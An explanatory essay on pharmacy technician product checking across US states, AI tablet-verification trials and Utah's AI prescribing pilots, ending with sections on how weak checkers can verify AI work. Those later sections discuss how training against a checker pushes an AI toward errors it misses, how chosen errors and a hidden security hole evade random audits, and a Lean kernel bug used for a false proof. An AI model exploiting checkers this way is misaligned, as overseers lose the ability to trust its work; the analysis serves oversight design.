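Wisconsin has not changed its rule on technician checking. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Agenda* (2026) for August lists more than a dozen changes to the chapter on pharmacy practice, but none to that section. Researchers could use the difference between Wisconsin and Iowa to learn whether mandatory audits keep error rates down. Auditors would recheck packages in similar pharmacies in both states, using the same method and without warning. The pharmacies would differ in other ways too, such as Iowa's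 compulsory scanners, so the comparison would be more convincing if it also covered the years before 2025.

### California's argument since 1988

California's dispute began over whether technicians should fill prescriptions at all. The Los Angeles Times' *'Pharmacy Technician' Plan Is Debated* describes a 1988 hearing on a proposal to let people with 480 hours of training count tablets, pour medicines and prepare labels in drugstores. The state board of pharmacy called these tasks "non-discretionary functions". Robert Toomajian, a board member, described them as "counting, pouring, licking and sticking" and estimated that they took up more than a third of most pharmacists' time. Pharmacists would remain responsible for the result, and those who employed technicians would have to counsel patients.

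Unionized pharmacists, some law enforcement agencies and the Gray Panthers, who campaigned for elderly people, opposed the plan. They expected lost jobs, stolen narcotics and more errors. In a survey by the Guild for Professional Pharmacists, a union, 87% of the pharmacists who replied expected the error rate to rise.

The survey shows how widespread the worry was among respondents, but it's poor evidence about errors. The respondents' jobs were at stake, and pharmacists who disliked the plan may have been more likely to reply. Respondents were also predicting what would happen if technicians filled prescriptions while pharmacists remained responsible for the final result. The later trials tested technician checking, so they neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

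The list of nondiscretionary tasks in the California Code of Regulations' *Duties of a Pharmacy Technician* (1992) includes taking drugs from stock, counting, pouring, mixing, putting the product in a container, labelling and packaging, but not checking.

But according to Drug Topics, it was already common in the 1980s for hospital technicians to check one another's work, and the board banned the practice in the early 1990s after chain pharmacies tried to extend it to community pharmacies. The ban split two professional societies that had both supported the 1988 plan. The hospital pharmacists' society wanted technician checking allowed again, while the California Pharmacists Association feared that technicians would go on to replace pharmacists in most roles, including talking to patients.

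The board remained divided even after Ambrose and the hospital pharmacy director Rita Shane had found that technicians made fewer checking errors than pharmacists. Members from hospitals favoured technician checking, while members from community pharmacies and those representing consumers opposed it. Opponents who feared for pharmacists' role had no reason to change their minds on learning that technicians were good at the job, since if anything this made replacement more plausible.

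In 2004 the board approved a two-year study at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. This time, technicians checked the cassettes while researchers recorded how pharmacists used the freed time on the wards. Ambrose told the board that ward pharmacists prevented errors in prescribing and in giving medicines. This recast a dispute over jobs as a proposal for patient safety, and the California Pharmacists Association dropped its opposition. Medical Xpress (2007) credits research by Cedars-Sinai and the University of California, San Francisco, with a key role in the board's decision.

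The resulting rule, *Technicians in Hospitals with Clinical Pharmacy Programs* (California Code of Regulations, 2006), took effect on January 6, 2007. It allows technicians to check unit-dose medicines and ward stock in acute care hospitals that have a clinical pharmacy program, once a pharmacist has approved the patients' orders. The rule doesn't extend to community pharmacies. Shane told Drug Topics that "we would never extrapolate our inpatient data to the community setting" because technicians there had different training and supervision.

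On November 6, 2025, the board approved an amendment that would let hospital technicians perform other nondiscretionary tasks that the hospital's pharmacist-in-charge considered appropriate and wrote into its policies. Hospitals that used technicians this way would have to send pharmacists to inpatient areas to provide clinical services. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Discussion and Consideration of Board Regulations* (2026) shows that the amendment wasn't yet in force in April 2026. The state's Department of Consumer Affairs had received it on January 13 and was still reviewing it, a step that comes before the formal public notice.

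The amendment would let each hospital decide what counts as nondiscretionary. Previously the board decided, listing the tasks in 1992 and adding one kind of checking in 2007 after years of argument. A pharmacist-in-charge knows the hospital's staff and equipment better than a state board does, but also works for the organization that would save money if the definition were broad.

### Who gains

Pharmacy chains have the clearest financial interest in delegation. They sought technician checking in California in the 1990s, and their trade association, NACDS, supported Colorado's bill. Independent owners can benefit too. At the 1988 hearing, Bill Pearson, a self-employed pharmacist in San Bernardino, said he had filled 190 prescriptions the day before and needed help so he could talk to patients.

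Professional societies gain something different from technician checking, which lets pharmacists spend more time on clinical work. That work carries more prestige and may bring in separate payments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1336* (2026) records that three speakers for the Colorado Pharmacists Society and one speaker for two pharmacy businesses supported the bill at a Senate committee hearing. The committee approved it by seven votes to none.

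The only opponent at that hearing spoke for AAP Colorado, the state's pediatricians' society. The summary doesn't give the reason. The same bill let pharmacists prescribe certain medicines for children as young as five, which seems more likely to have worried pediatricians than letting technicians check filled prescriptions, so their opposition shouldn't count as evidence against technician checking.

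Unions want to protect pharmacists' jobs and chains stand to save money, but neither interest shows whether their arguments are right or wrong. Technicians may gain status and a route to promotion, though Iowa's pilot suggested they may also face more stress. The Pharmacy Technician Certification Board gains candidates whenever a state accepts or requires its certificates. Patients have the most at stake but are hard to organize. Consumer representatives took part in California's dispute, but no patients' group spoke at the Colorado hearing.

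### Do pharmacists catch clinical mistakes at the last look?

Staff at St. Paul's in Vancouver pointed out that a pharmacist checking a package may notice that the order itself is dangerous. Technicians aren't trained to notice this. Supporters of technician checking reply that clinical review has already happened, so the final check should only cover the product.

The reply is stronger for some pharmacies than for others. In the Wisconsin pharmacies that Odukoya and colleagues observed, the pharmacist did both jobs in one check, so splitting them needn't reduce the number of times a pharmacist considers the order. In a hospital where pharmacists approve orders and later check the drawers, delegating the drawer check removes a second chance to catch a bad order. That second chance is worth most when a different pharmacist does the checking, because someone who misjudged an order once may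 well misjudge it again.

The loss depends on how often a pharmacist's second look catches an unsuitable order. Suppose doctors write 1,000 unsuitable orders in a year and clinical review stops 900 of them. If pharmacists would notice ten more at the final check, delegation lets those ten through. To make up for them, pharmacists would have to use the time they gain to prevent at least ten equally serious errors elsewhere. The Cedars-Sinai work suggests that ward pharmacists can do a lot of good. But the trials that compared checkers counted only product errors, so they can't show whether that good outweighs the loss.

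A hospital could test this objection at little expense by asking pharmacists, for a month before delegating, to record every package they stopped for a clinical reason and how serious the problem was. If they stopped almost none, the objection would have little force there. If they stopped several dangerous orders, the hospital could keep a second clinical review for the riskiest drugs and let technicians check everything else.

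### Will employers cut pharmacists' hours?

Supporters promise that pharmacists will spend the time they gain on patients, but an employer may prefer to save the wages. At the median pay for 2025, replacing a half-time pharmacist with a half-time technician saves about $47,600 a year, while keeping the pharmacist and adding a half-time technician adds about $22,900 a year in wages. Unless patients or insurers pay for the extra care, cutting pharmacists' hours is more profitable.

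Iowa's legislature anticipated this in the Iowa Code's *Technician product verification programs* (2018), which lets the board require a plan showing that pharmacists' on-site hours "will not be reduced" and will go to patient care. The 2019 rule applied that requirement to every participating pharmacy and, outside institutions, allowed at most three checking technicians per pharmacist at a time. The 2025 rule contains neither provision. It states that the purpose of technician checking is to redirect pharmacists' time, but a statement of purpose is much harder to enforce than a ban on cutting hours.

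Colorado requires each pharmacy to create and keep a plan for how pharmacists' hours "will be maintained and redirected" to patient care. The Colorado State Board of Pharmacy (2026), in its summary for licensees, mentions only redirecting the saved hours, so a reader could easily miss the duty to maintain them. Even the full wording allows pharmacists' time per prescription to fall. If a pharmacy's prescriptions rise by 20% and its pharmacists' hours stay the same, it has maintained the hours, but the pharmacists have a sixth less time for each prescription.

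Paying for pharmacists' care may protect their hours better than planning does. The same Colorado act requires many health plans to cover services that pharmacists are licensed to provide, and it expands payment under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A pharmacy that can bill for pharmacists' care has a reason not to cut their hours.

California's pending amendment would require hospitals to send pharmacists to the wards, but a companion change would let the pharmacist-in-charge set the ratio of pharmacists to technicians for inpatient prescriptions. The current minimum is one pharmacist for every two technicians. A hospital could therefore send some pharmacists to the wards and still employ fewer of them overall.

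Pharmacists in the pilots moved their time to patient care, but the objection is about what a company does years later, when profits fall and nobody is measuring. The objection could be right even if technicians never missed an error. If boards published pharmacists' hours per thousand prescriptions before and after each pharmacy adopted technician checking, anyone could see whether employers had kept the promise.

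### Who is responsible for a missed error?

Critics also worry that if two technicians handle a package and no pharmacist sees it, nobody will clearly be responsible for a mistake. Most rules do assign responsibility, usually to a pharmacist. California makes a pharmacist responsible for ensuring that technicians' work is done "completely, safely and without risk of harm to patients". A 2024 Iowa law, reproduced in the Emily Jerry Foundation's *Keynote at Mount Sinai Health System's Medication Safety Together Summit*, keeps the licensed pharmacist responsible for work delegated to technicians.

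That pharmacist is easy to identify in Wisconsin, where the managing and supervising pharmacists must sign and date a document accepting responsibility and stating the dates on which supervision begins and ends. A draft of North Carolina's rule, filed with the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, prohibits the pharmacist-manager from delegating oversight of the checks and requires records that identify the technician who made each check. Colorado's legislature left the question open and told the board to cover "liability issues" in its rules.

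These provisions mostly determine whom a board can discipline. Courts largely decide whether an injured patient can recover money from the technician, the pharmacist or the company. It may be unfair to punish a pharmacist for a package that the pharmacist never saw, especially if an employer insisted on the arrangement. Under Colorado's act, a pharmacist "may" delegate and must use reasonable professional judgment in doing so, which gives a pharmacist some grounds to refuse, though the employer may still find other ways to penalize a pharmacist who does.

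Making pharmacists responsible for technicians' errors gives them a reason to train technicians well and audit them honestly. But it also gives nervous pharmacists a reason to recheck everything, which wastes the time that delegation was meant to free. A rule that instead held supervising pharmacists responsible for training, auditing and, when necessary, suspending checkers would reduce that temptation, because they can control those things but not whether a technician misreads a label.

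### Are sterile and chemotherapy products different?

A tablet has a colour, a shape and usually an imprint, so a checker can compare it with a reference image. But once a technician has injected a drug into a bag of fluid, the correct dose and ten times that dose may look identical. With chemotherapy drugs, the gap between an effective dose and a fatal one can also be small. The main assumption behind delegation is that the checker can tell from the finished package whether it matches the order, and that assumption fails for these products.

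California's 2007 rule deals with this by requiring a pharmacist to check any compounded or repackaged product before technicians may use it to fill drawers and stock wards. The checking technician therefore only has to confirm that the right bag is in the right drawer. The text filed in North Carolina has a similar condition for compounded drugs that go into ward stock or unit-dose systems.

North Carolina has nevertheless begun to let technicians check some compounding. Since May 2026, technicians with a certificate in sterile preparation may check products that an automated compounding device has prepared. With a further certificate, they may also check low-risk, nonsterile products that other technicians make in batches, using the same recipe for every patient. Technicians who qualified through an associate's degree need neither certificate, although a general degree doesn't show that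 its holder can spot an error in sterile work.

Both extensions cover products made by a process that someone can inspect. A machine may record what it measured, and a fixed recipe lets the checker apply the same standard every time. Neither extension covers the riskiest case, a single dose that a technician mixes by hand for one patient.

The trial by Abbasi and Franz, in which technicians checked sterile preparations with technological help, supports cautiously letting technicians check similar preparations with similar equipment. It was too small to rule out a rare but fatal kind of error that one group misses more often than the other. It also doesn't support letting technicians judge a finished bag by eye, which pharmacists can't do reliably either. Whoever makes the final check needs a trustworthy record of what went into the bag, such as a barcode scan, a weight or a photograph of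 the syringe.

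## When machines help the checker or do the checking

The most common record of this kind is a barcode scan. According to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*, the share of US hospitals using machine-readable codes to verify dispensing rose from 5.7% in 2002 to 61.9% in 2017. Newer AI models compare the tablets themselves with a reference image. Both can catch errors that people miss, but both also make mistakes, and the benefit depends on how the checker responds to them.

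### What a barcode scan catches

The barcode on a manufacturer's bottle identifies the drug, strength and form. When a technician scans it, the pharmacy's computer compares the code with the order and warns of any mismatch. *Scan bar codes to catch and prevent product selection errors*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, calls this an automated double check of the product and strength. A tired person can confuse two bottles with similar names and colours, but their codes differ, so a working scanner should catch nearly every wrong bottle.

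Scanning misses other errors. The barcode is the same whether the technician counts 30 tablets or 60. If someone has poured leftover tablets into the wrong stock bottle, the bottle still scans correctly. After a typing error at order entry, the wrong bottle can pass the scan because it matches the mistyped order. People also skip scans. For example, a technician who needs three bottles may scan one of them three times. Wrong drugs and strengths were a small share of the errors in Iowa's pilots, so even if scanning removed most of them, a pharmacy's total error rate might barely change.

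Weighing medicine can catch wrong counts. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* describes equipment that Sanno Hospital introduced in October 2024. The equipment scans the barcode on a blister pack and converts the medicine's weight into a quantity. Such systems sometimes give a warning even when the drug and quantity are correct.

False warnings can teach staff to ignore real ones. NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, describes a prescription for 5 mg tablets of Jakafi, a drug for certain blood disorders. The order was correct, but the pharmacy put the label on a bottle of 15 mg tablets. The pharmacist scanned the bottle, got an error alert, assumed that the scan hadn't worked and overrode it. Staff there were used to alerts for products whose codes were missing from the computer. The patient noticed that the medicine looked different. Iowa's ban on technicians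 overriding warnings addresses this problem of staff dismissing correct alerts.

In *Assessment of technician barcode scanning verification compared to pharmacist verification*, Shelton, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used a non-inferiority design to compare technicians' scans with pharmacists' visual checks of prepackaged first doses at one large hospital. The order of the checks affects which errors such a comparison finds. If technicians scan packages that pharmacists have already approved, they find errors the pharmacists missed, while reversing the order reveals errors the scanner missed. Errors that both checks miss go undetected in either order.

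### When two checks are worth less than they seem

Suppose one check misses a share m₁ of errors and another misses a share m₂. If the misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by one check is no more or less likely to be missed by the other, the share of errors that both miss is m₁ × m₂. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%.

Independence can fail because some errors are hard for both checks. Suppose each check misses 5% of easy errors, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 55% of hard ones. Each check still misses 10% overall, but both miss

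0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of errors, even if neither checker knows what the other decided. Independence also fails if the second checker simply follows the first. With a fill error rate of 0.2%, a million packages include 2,000 wrong ones, and the number left after two checks varies tenfold:

| Relation between the checks | Errors both miss | Wrong packages left per million |
|---|---|---|
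| Independent | 1% | 20 |
| Some errors are hard for both | 3.25% | 65 |
| Second checker copies the first | 10% | 200 |

Errors by a scanner and a person are probably closer to independent than errors by two people, because a scanner doesn't mix up similar-looking labels. Both can still miss the error when the order itself is wrong.

Independence also affects estimates of hidden errors. Suppose a visual check finds 40 wrong packages, a scan of the same packages finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. If the checks are independent, there are about 40 × 45 / 36 = 50 wrong packages in all. The two checks found 49 between them, so they missed about one. If some errors are hard for both checks to catch, they missed more than that, and we can't tell from the two lists how many more.

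### A trial of AI advice

A barcode scan misses wrong tablets that come from a bottle with the right code, but an AI model that recognizes tablets could catch them. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model helps pharmacists. Thirty pharmacists each did 200 mock checks on a computer, comparing a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image. They did 100 checks with AI help and 100 without, in random order.

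Half of the pharmacists saw a "black box" display, which used ticks and crosses to show whether the tablets' imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) matched the order. The other half also saw a chart of 50 estimates the model had made from the same photograph. The more scattered the estimates were, the lower the model's confidence was.

In each set of 100 checks, 24 packages were wrong. The model's normal accuracy was 98.46%, but the researchers lowered it to 79% by including extra mistakes to see how pharmacists responded to bad advice. The model rejected 22 of the 24 wrong packages and accepted two. It also rejected 16 of the 76 correct packages.

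| Package and AI advice | Correct decisions without help | With black-box help | With uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong package, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong package, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right package, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right package, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All packages | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

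The black-box group had the highest overall accuracy, but that figure mostly reflects performance on correct packages. Combining the rows for wrong packages gives detection rates of 81% without help, 91% with the black box and 95% with uncertainty shown. The false alarm rates, in the same order, were 5.4%, 4.6% and 7.6%. The uncertainty display looks like the better choice, since a missed error is usually worse than a recheck.

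Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart also decided faster than pharmacists without help, except when the AI rejected a correct package. Black-box help never saved time. When the AI wrongly rejected a package, pharmacists took 7.6 seconds on average with the uncertainty chart and 9.3 with the black box.

### What pharmacists did when the AI was wrong

The trial by Lester and colleagues can't show whether a wrong approval from the AI makes a pharmacist more likely to miss an error. They conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty protected pharmacists from its wrong approvals, because pharmacists who saw it caught 83.3% of those errors, compared with 76.7% in the black-box group. But this comparison uses only two images, each seen by 15 pharmacists per group, so the difference is between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30 and could easily be chance. Together, the groups caught 80% of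 these errors, almost the same as the 81.2% that pharmacists caught without help.

There is much better evidence that pharmacists adopted the AI's false alarms. Without help, they rejected 5.4% of correct packages. When the AI wrongly advised rejection, they rejected 13.8% with uncertainty shown and 18.8% with the black box, based on 240 decisions in each group. Part of this increase may come from the images, because the checks without help used different ones. The researchers took the AI's mistakes from photographs the model had actually misjudged, and these may be harder for people too.

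With AI help, pharmacists accepted 52 of 720 wrong packages. The AI had correctly flagged 40 of those 52, so most of the remaining errors happened because pharmacists overruled good advice, as in the Jakafi case. If they had sent back every package the AI flagged, they would have missed only 12, or 1.7%. This is close to the 1.6% expected if the AI and the pharmacists missed errors independently, which is the AI's miss rate (two in 24) multiplied by that of pharmacists without help (18.8%). However, the AI missed only two images, which is far too few to establish independence.

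Giving the AI a veto would also send back many correct packages. If all the errors of a 98.46% accurate model were false alarms, it would reject about 154 correct packages in every 10,000, and perhaps 20 incorrect ones.

The pharmacists' eye movements suggest they didn't follow the AI blindly. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track where participants in the same trial looked. Between 19% and 26% of their fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) went to the AI's displays. They looked at the photograph of the filled bottle just as often, and the median time they spent on it rose from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong. But in about 42% of checks with AI help, they looked at the AI's ticks and crosses first, which may have influenced how they saw the tablets.

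The two papers favour different displays. Tsai and colleagues prefer the simple one because pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart spent longer studying the filled bottle, a median of 0.92 seconds instead of 0.80. Their analysis excluded 795 of the 6,000 checks, largely to remove extreme viewing times. Lester and colleagues prefer showing uncertainty, and their preference is better supported because it rests on errors caught and total decision time. The companion paper *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* examines the same displays, and Lester and colleagues report that showing uncertainty increased trust. More trust improves safety only if pharmacists trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

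Showing the AI's advice only after the pharmacist has made an initial decision might keep the two checks more independent. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI, whether it was right or wrong, when they saw its advice at that point. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026) studies the same question in pharmacy. A useful trial would also measure how many errors pharmacists catch with each timing, since trust is only a means of catching them.

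### Can a faulty tool help a weak checker?

A tool can raise a checker's detection rate by pointing out errors, and lower it by approving errors that the checker would otherwise have caught. Suppose the tool flags a share m of errors. If the checker catches a share s₁ of the errors it flags and s₀ of those it approves, the overall detection rate is

m × s₁ + (1 − m) × s₀

A checker who copies the tool has s₁ = 100% and s₀ = 0%, so the detection rate is m. If the tool catches 80% of errors, a checker who catches 60% alone would catch more by copying it, while one who catches 95% alone would catch fewer. In both cases, the pharmacy would have only one real check.

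Based on the black-box group's results, the tool would improve on pharmacists' unaided rate of 81.2% if it flagged more than about 30% of errors. But s₀ is very uncertain. If it were 59%, near the low end of the range consistent with 23 out of 30, the tool would have to flag about 68% of errors.

These figures might not hold in ordinary work. In the trial, 24% of packages were wrong. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* cites a study of community pharmacies that found 278 wrong drugs, strengths or labels in 109,558 prescriptions, or 0.25%. The trial's AI also made mistakes often enough to keep pharmacists suspicious. At its normal accuracy, it would be wrong about once in 65 packages, so a checker might stop questioning it.

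The trial also tested only pharmacists. AI help might raise detection rates more for technicians than for pharmacists if technicians have more room to improve, but the hospital trials suggest that the two groups start out about equal at this task. Repeating the trial with technicians would settle this, especially if it included many more than two wrong approvals.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI handles mild to moderate acne and that clinicians take over any case that needs more than a topical treatment. In this pilot experts check the machine, which makes a clinical decision that technician checking always leaves to a pharmacist.

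Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement. This resembles the way technicians in Wisconsin earn the right to check packages:

| | Checking technician in Wisconsin | Nolla's AI in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Full review before release | 500 packages, by a pharmacist | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
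| Full review afterwards | None | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Long-term review | At least 5% of packages | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Standard | 99.8% accuracy | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

The main difference is that once full review ends, the technician in Wisconsin still checks every package before a patient gets it, while Utah, from the second stage on, doesn't require a physician to see a prescription before it is issued. A review in Utah can then only correct a mistake after the fact. That is easier to accept for acne creams than for drugs that can do serious harm within a week.

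The standards also measure different things. A package either matches the order or doesn't, but two good physicians may choose different acne treatments, so 95% agreement isn't necessarily worse than 99.8% accuracy. But an overall agreement rate can hide the cases that matter most. If 5% of patients shouldn't get a prescription, an AI that prescribed creams to everyone would still reach 95% agreement if the creams suited the other patients. In the state's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate monthly agreement rates for approvals and refusals, which are more informative than a single rate.

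Small numbers limit the safety test too. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, an AI that physicians agree with only 92% of the time would pass the 95% standard nearly one time in five. By the rule of three, seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out only rates above 3%, and seeing none in 500 rules out rates above 0.6%. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could show much more about agreement, but they could not show what happens when patients use the medicine.

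The two physicians review each prescription separately, but both see the AI's proposal. If it sways them both, their approvals aren't independent, and the agreement rate will be too high. Nolla could test this by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice. It could also plant a few unsuitable prescriptions during the first stage, while nothing reaches a patient without approval, and count how many the physicians stop.

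Doctors and state officials have already disagreed about how much oversight is enough. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce promised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) to involve the board more in future pilots, and a state official told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot. Nolla's contract with the state bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI causes (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). This gives the company a reason to find mistakes even when the state doesn't require a review.

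A technician who qualifies in March will probably check in much the same way in April, but a company can replace an AI model overnight. The first 100 patients' results might then be weak evidence about the new version, so a cautious regulator would require full review again after any substantial update.

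## What theory says a weak checker can guarantee

Technicians can match pharmacists at product verification partly because the job suits a less qualified checker. A pharmacist has already approved the order, so the technician knows what the package should contain. There are few kinds of possible error, such as a wrong drug, strength, count or label, and most are visible in the finished package. Matching a package to an order also takes much less skill than deciding what to prescribe. If any of these conditions fails, the check becomes unreliable. For example, a technician can't verify a hand-mixed chemotherapy bag by eye because a wrong dose may not be visible.

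AI systems produce some work that meets all of these conditions and some that meets none:

| Work | Is the right answer settled in advance? | Are errors visible in the finished work? | Is matching easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle of tablets | Yes, in the approved order | Mostly | Yes |
| Formal proof of a stated theorem | Yes, once experts agree on the statement | Yes, to a proof-checking program | Yes, by a wide margin |
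| Conference schedule | Yes, in the records of who is free when | Yes, as clashes | Usually |
| Computer program with tests | Partly | Only in the cases the tests cover | Often |
| Legal contract | Partly | Some appear only in a later dispute | Somewhat |
| Advice on research strategy | No | Often only after someone has followed it | Unclear |

Software falls in the middle. A weak checker can run the tests and compare the results, but a program may pass every test and still give wrong results in a case nobody thought of. One proposal would settle more of the answer in advance by having people approve short contracts for software and machines check each change against them.

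### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, are the strongest AI example of what a weak checker can guarantee. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't need to work out why a step is useful or how anyone thought of it, so it can check even a proof that took decades of work or a powerful AI model to find.

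On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as a large class of problems thought to be intractable. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The writing doesn't affect the Lean check, because Lean's kernel checks only the formal version.

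The kernel is a weak checker because it has no mathematical insight, but it may still need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to check it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Someone still has to approve the statement

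Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A formal version about all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Failed attempts to prove it would probably expose the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because Lean would accept its proof.

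This happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Five experts reviewed the proof. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues later reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

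The experts' work was analogous to clinical review, and the kernel's to product verification. A kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, just as a technician will pass a package that matches a dangerous order.

Approving the statement can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and so unprovable. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof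 doesn't rule out that mistake.

People can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked "the proof" could easily think it had checked that theorem.

In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The pharmacy equivalent is a mislabelled stock bottle. Guu argues that expert communities must judge definitions and recheck them as the code changes.

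### Accidental errors and chosen errors

A detection rate measured on accidental errors can be useless against errors that someone has chosen. Suppose 98% of errors belong to a common class, such as wrong counts, and a checker catches 99% of them. The other 2% belong to a rare class that the checker never catches. The average detection rate is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 0% ≈ 97%

which is also the average for technicians in the two studies that Wilson found. But if a producer knows about the rare class and makes only errors of that kind, the checker catches none of them.

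Planted errors may not reveal the weakness. If testers plant 280 errors in the natural proportions, only five or six belong to the rare class. If they copy errors from a log of mistakes this checker caught, none belong to that class, and the measured catch rate is 99%.

A checker who catches 80% of both classes looks much worse on average but is safer against a hostile producer. If the producer puts every deliberate error in the rare class, this checker catches more errors overall once deliberate errors exceed 17.5% of the total. Which checker is better therefore depends on who or what is making the errors.

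Training can steer an AI system toward errors that a checker misses, even if the system has no hostile intentions. Suppose developers reward work that the checker approves, and the system's initial work contains 10,000 errors in the proportions above. The checker misses 98 common errors and all 200 rare ones, so two-thirds of the rewarded errors are rare. If the system's next errors occur in those proportions, the detection rate falls from 97% to 33%. After another round, it falls below 1%. Real training is less tidy, but it also favors errors the checker misses whenever the checker's approval is the only reward.

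The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, for which it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing the theorem statements but no proofs. The tool then confirms that the submission proves exactly those statements, using only permitted assumptions. It would therefore catch a changed theorem, the equivalent of a pharmacy filler rewriting the order to match the package.

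Even a very good checker can accept a wrong proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). One defence is to run several independently written kernels and investigate when they disagree (presentation by Lean, 2026). An attacker then needs one proof that all of them accept. This works best if the kernels' authors haven't made the same mistakes.

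### What a random audit can catch

Random audits are harder to evade because the producer can't predict which items the auditor will open. If an auditor samples 5% of packages at random and k packages are wrong, the chance of sampling at least one wrong package is about

1 − 0.95^k

| Wrong packages (k) | Chance that a 5% audit samples at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
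| 90 | 99% |

The audit is likely to expose a producer who needs many bad items to get through, but not one who needs just a single bad item. To have a 95% chance of sampling a single bad item, the auditor must check 95% of the items. In pharmacies, a 5% audit is mainly a way to estimate how often a checker makes mistakes. But if an AI system hides a single security hole in 1,000 changes to a program, a 5% review will probably miss it.

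The auditor must also recognize the wrong packages in the sample. If the auditor notices 85% of them, the chance of exposing a producer with 20 wrong packages falls from 64% to 58%.

If all the bad items are in places the audit never covers, it has no chance of finding them, however many there are. An auditor who samples only the morning's work won't find errors made in the afternoon, and one who looks only for the types of error on Wisconsin's list will miss expired medicines. To avoid such gaps, an auditor should sample from all the work, choose the sample only after the producer has finished, and look for every kind of error that matters.

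### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a way for a weak checker to get a guarantee against chosen errors. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the two standard requirements:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
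- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with some small probability δ.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and has studied the protocol, as long as it can't predict the verifier's random choices. It limits the chance that the verifier will accept even the hardest error to catch, whereas a detection rate is an average over the errors that happened to occur.

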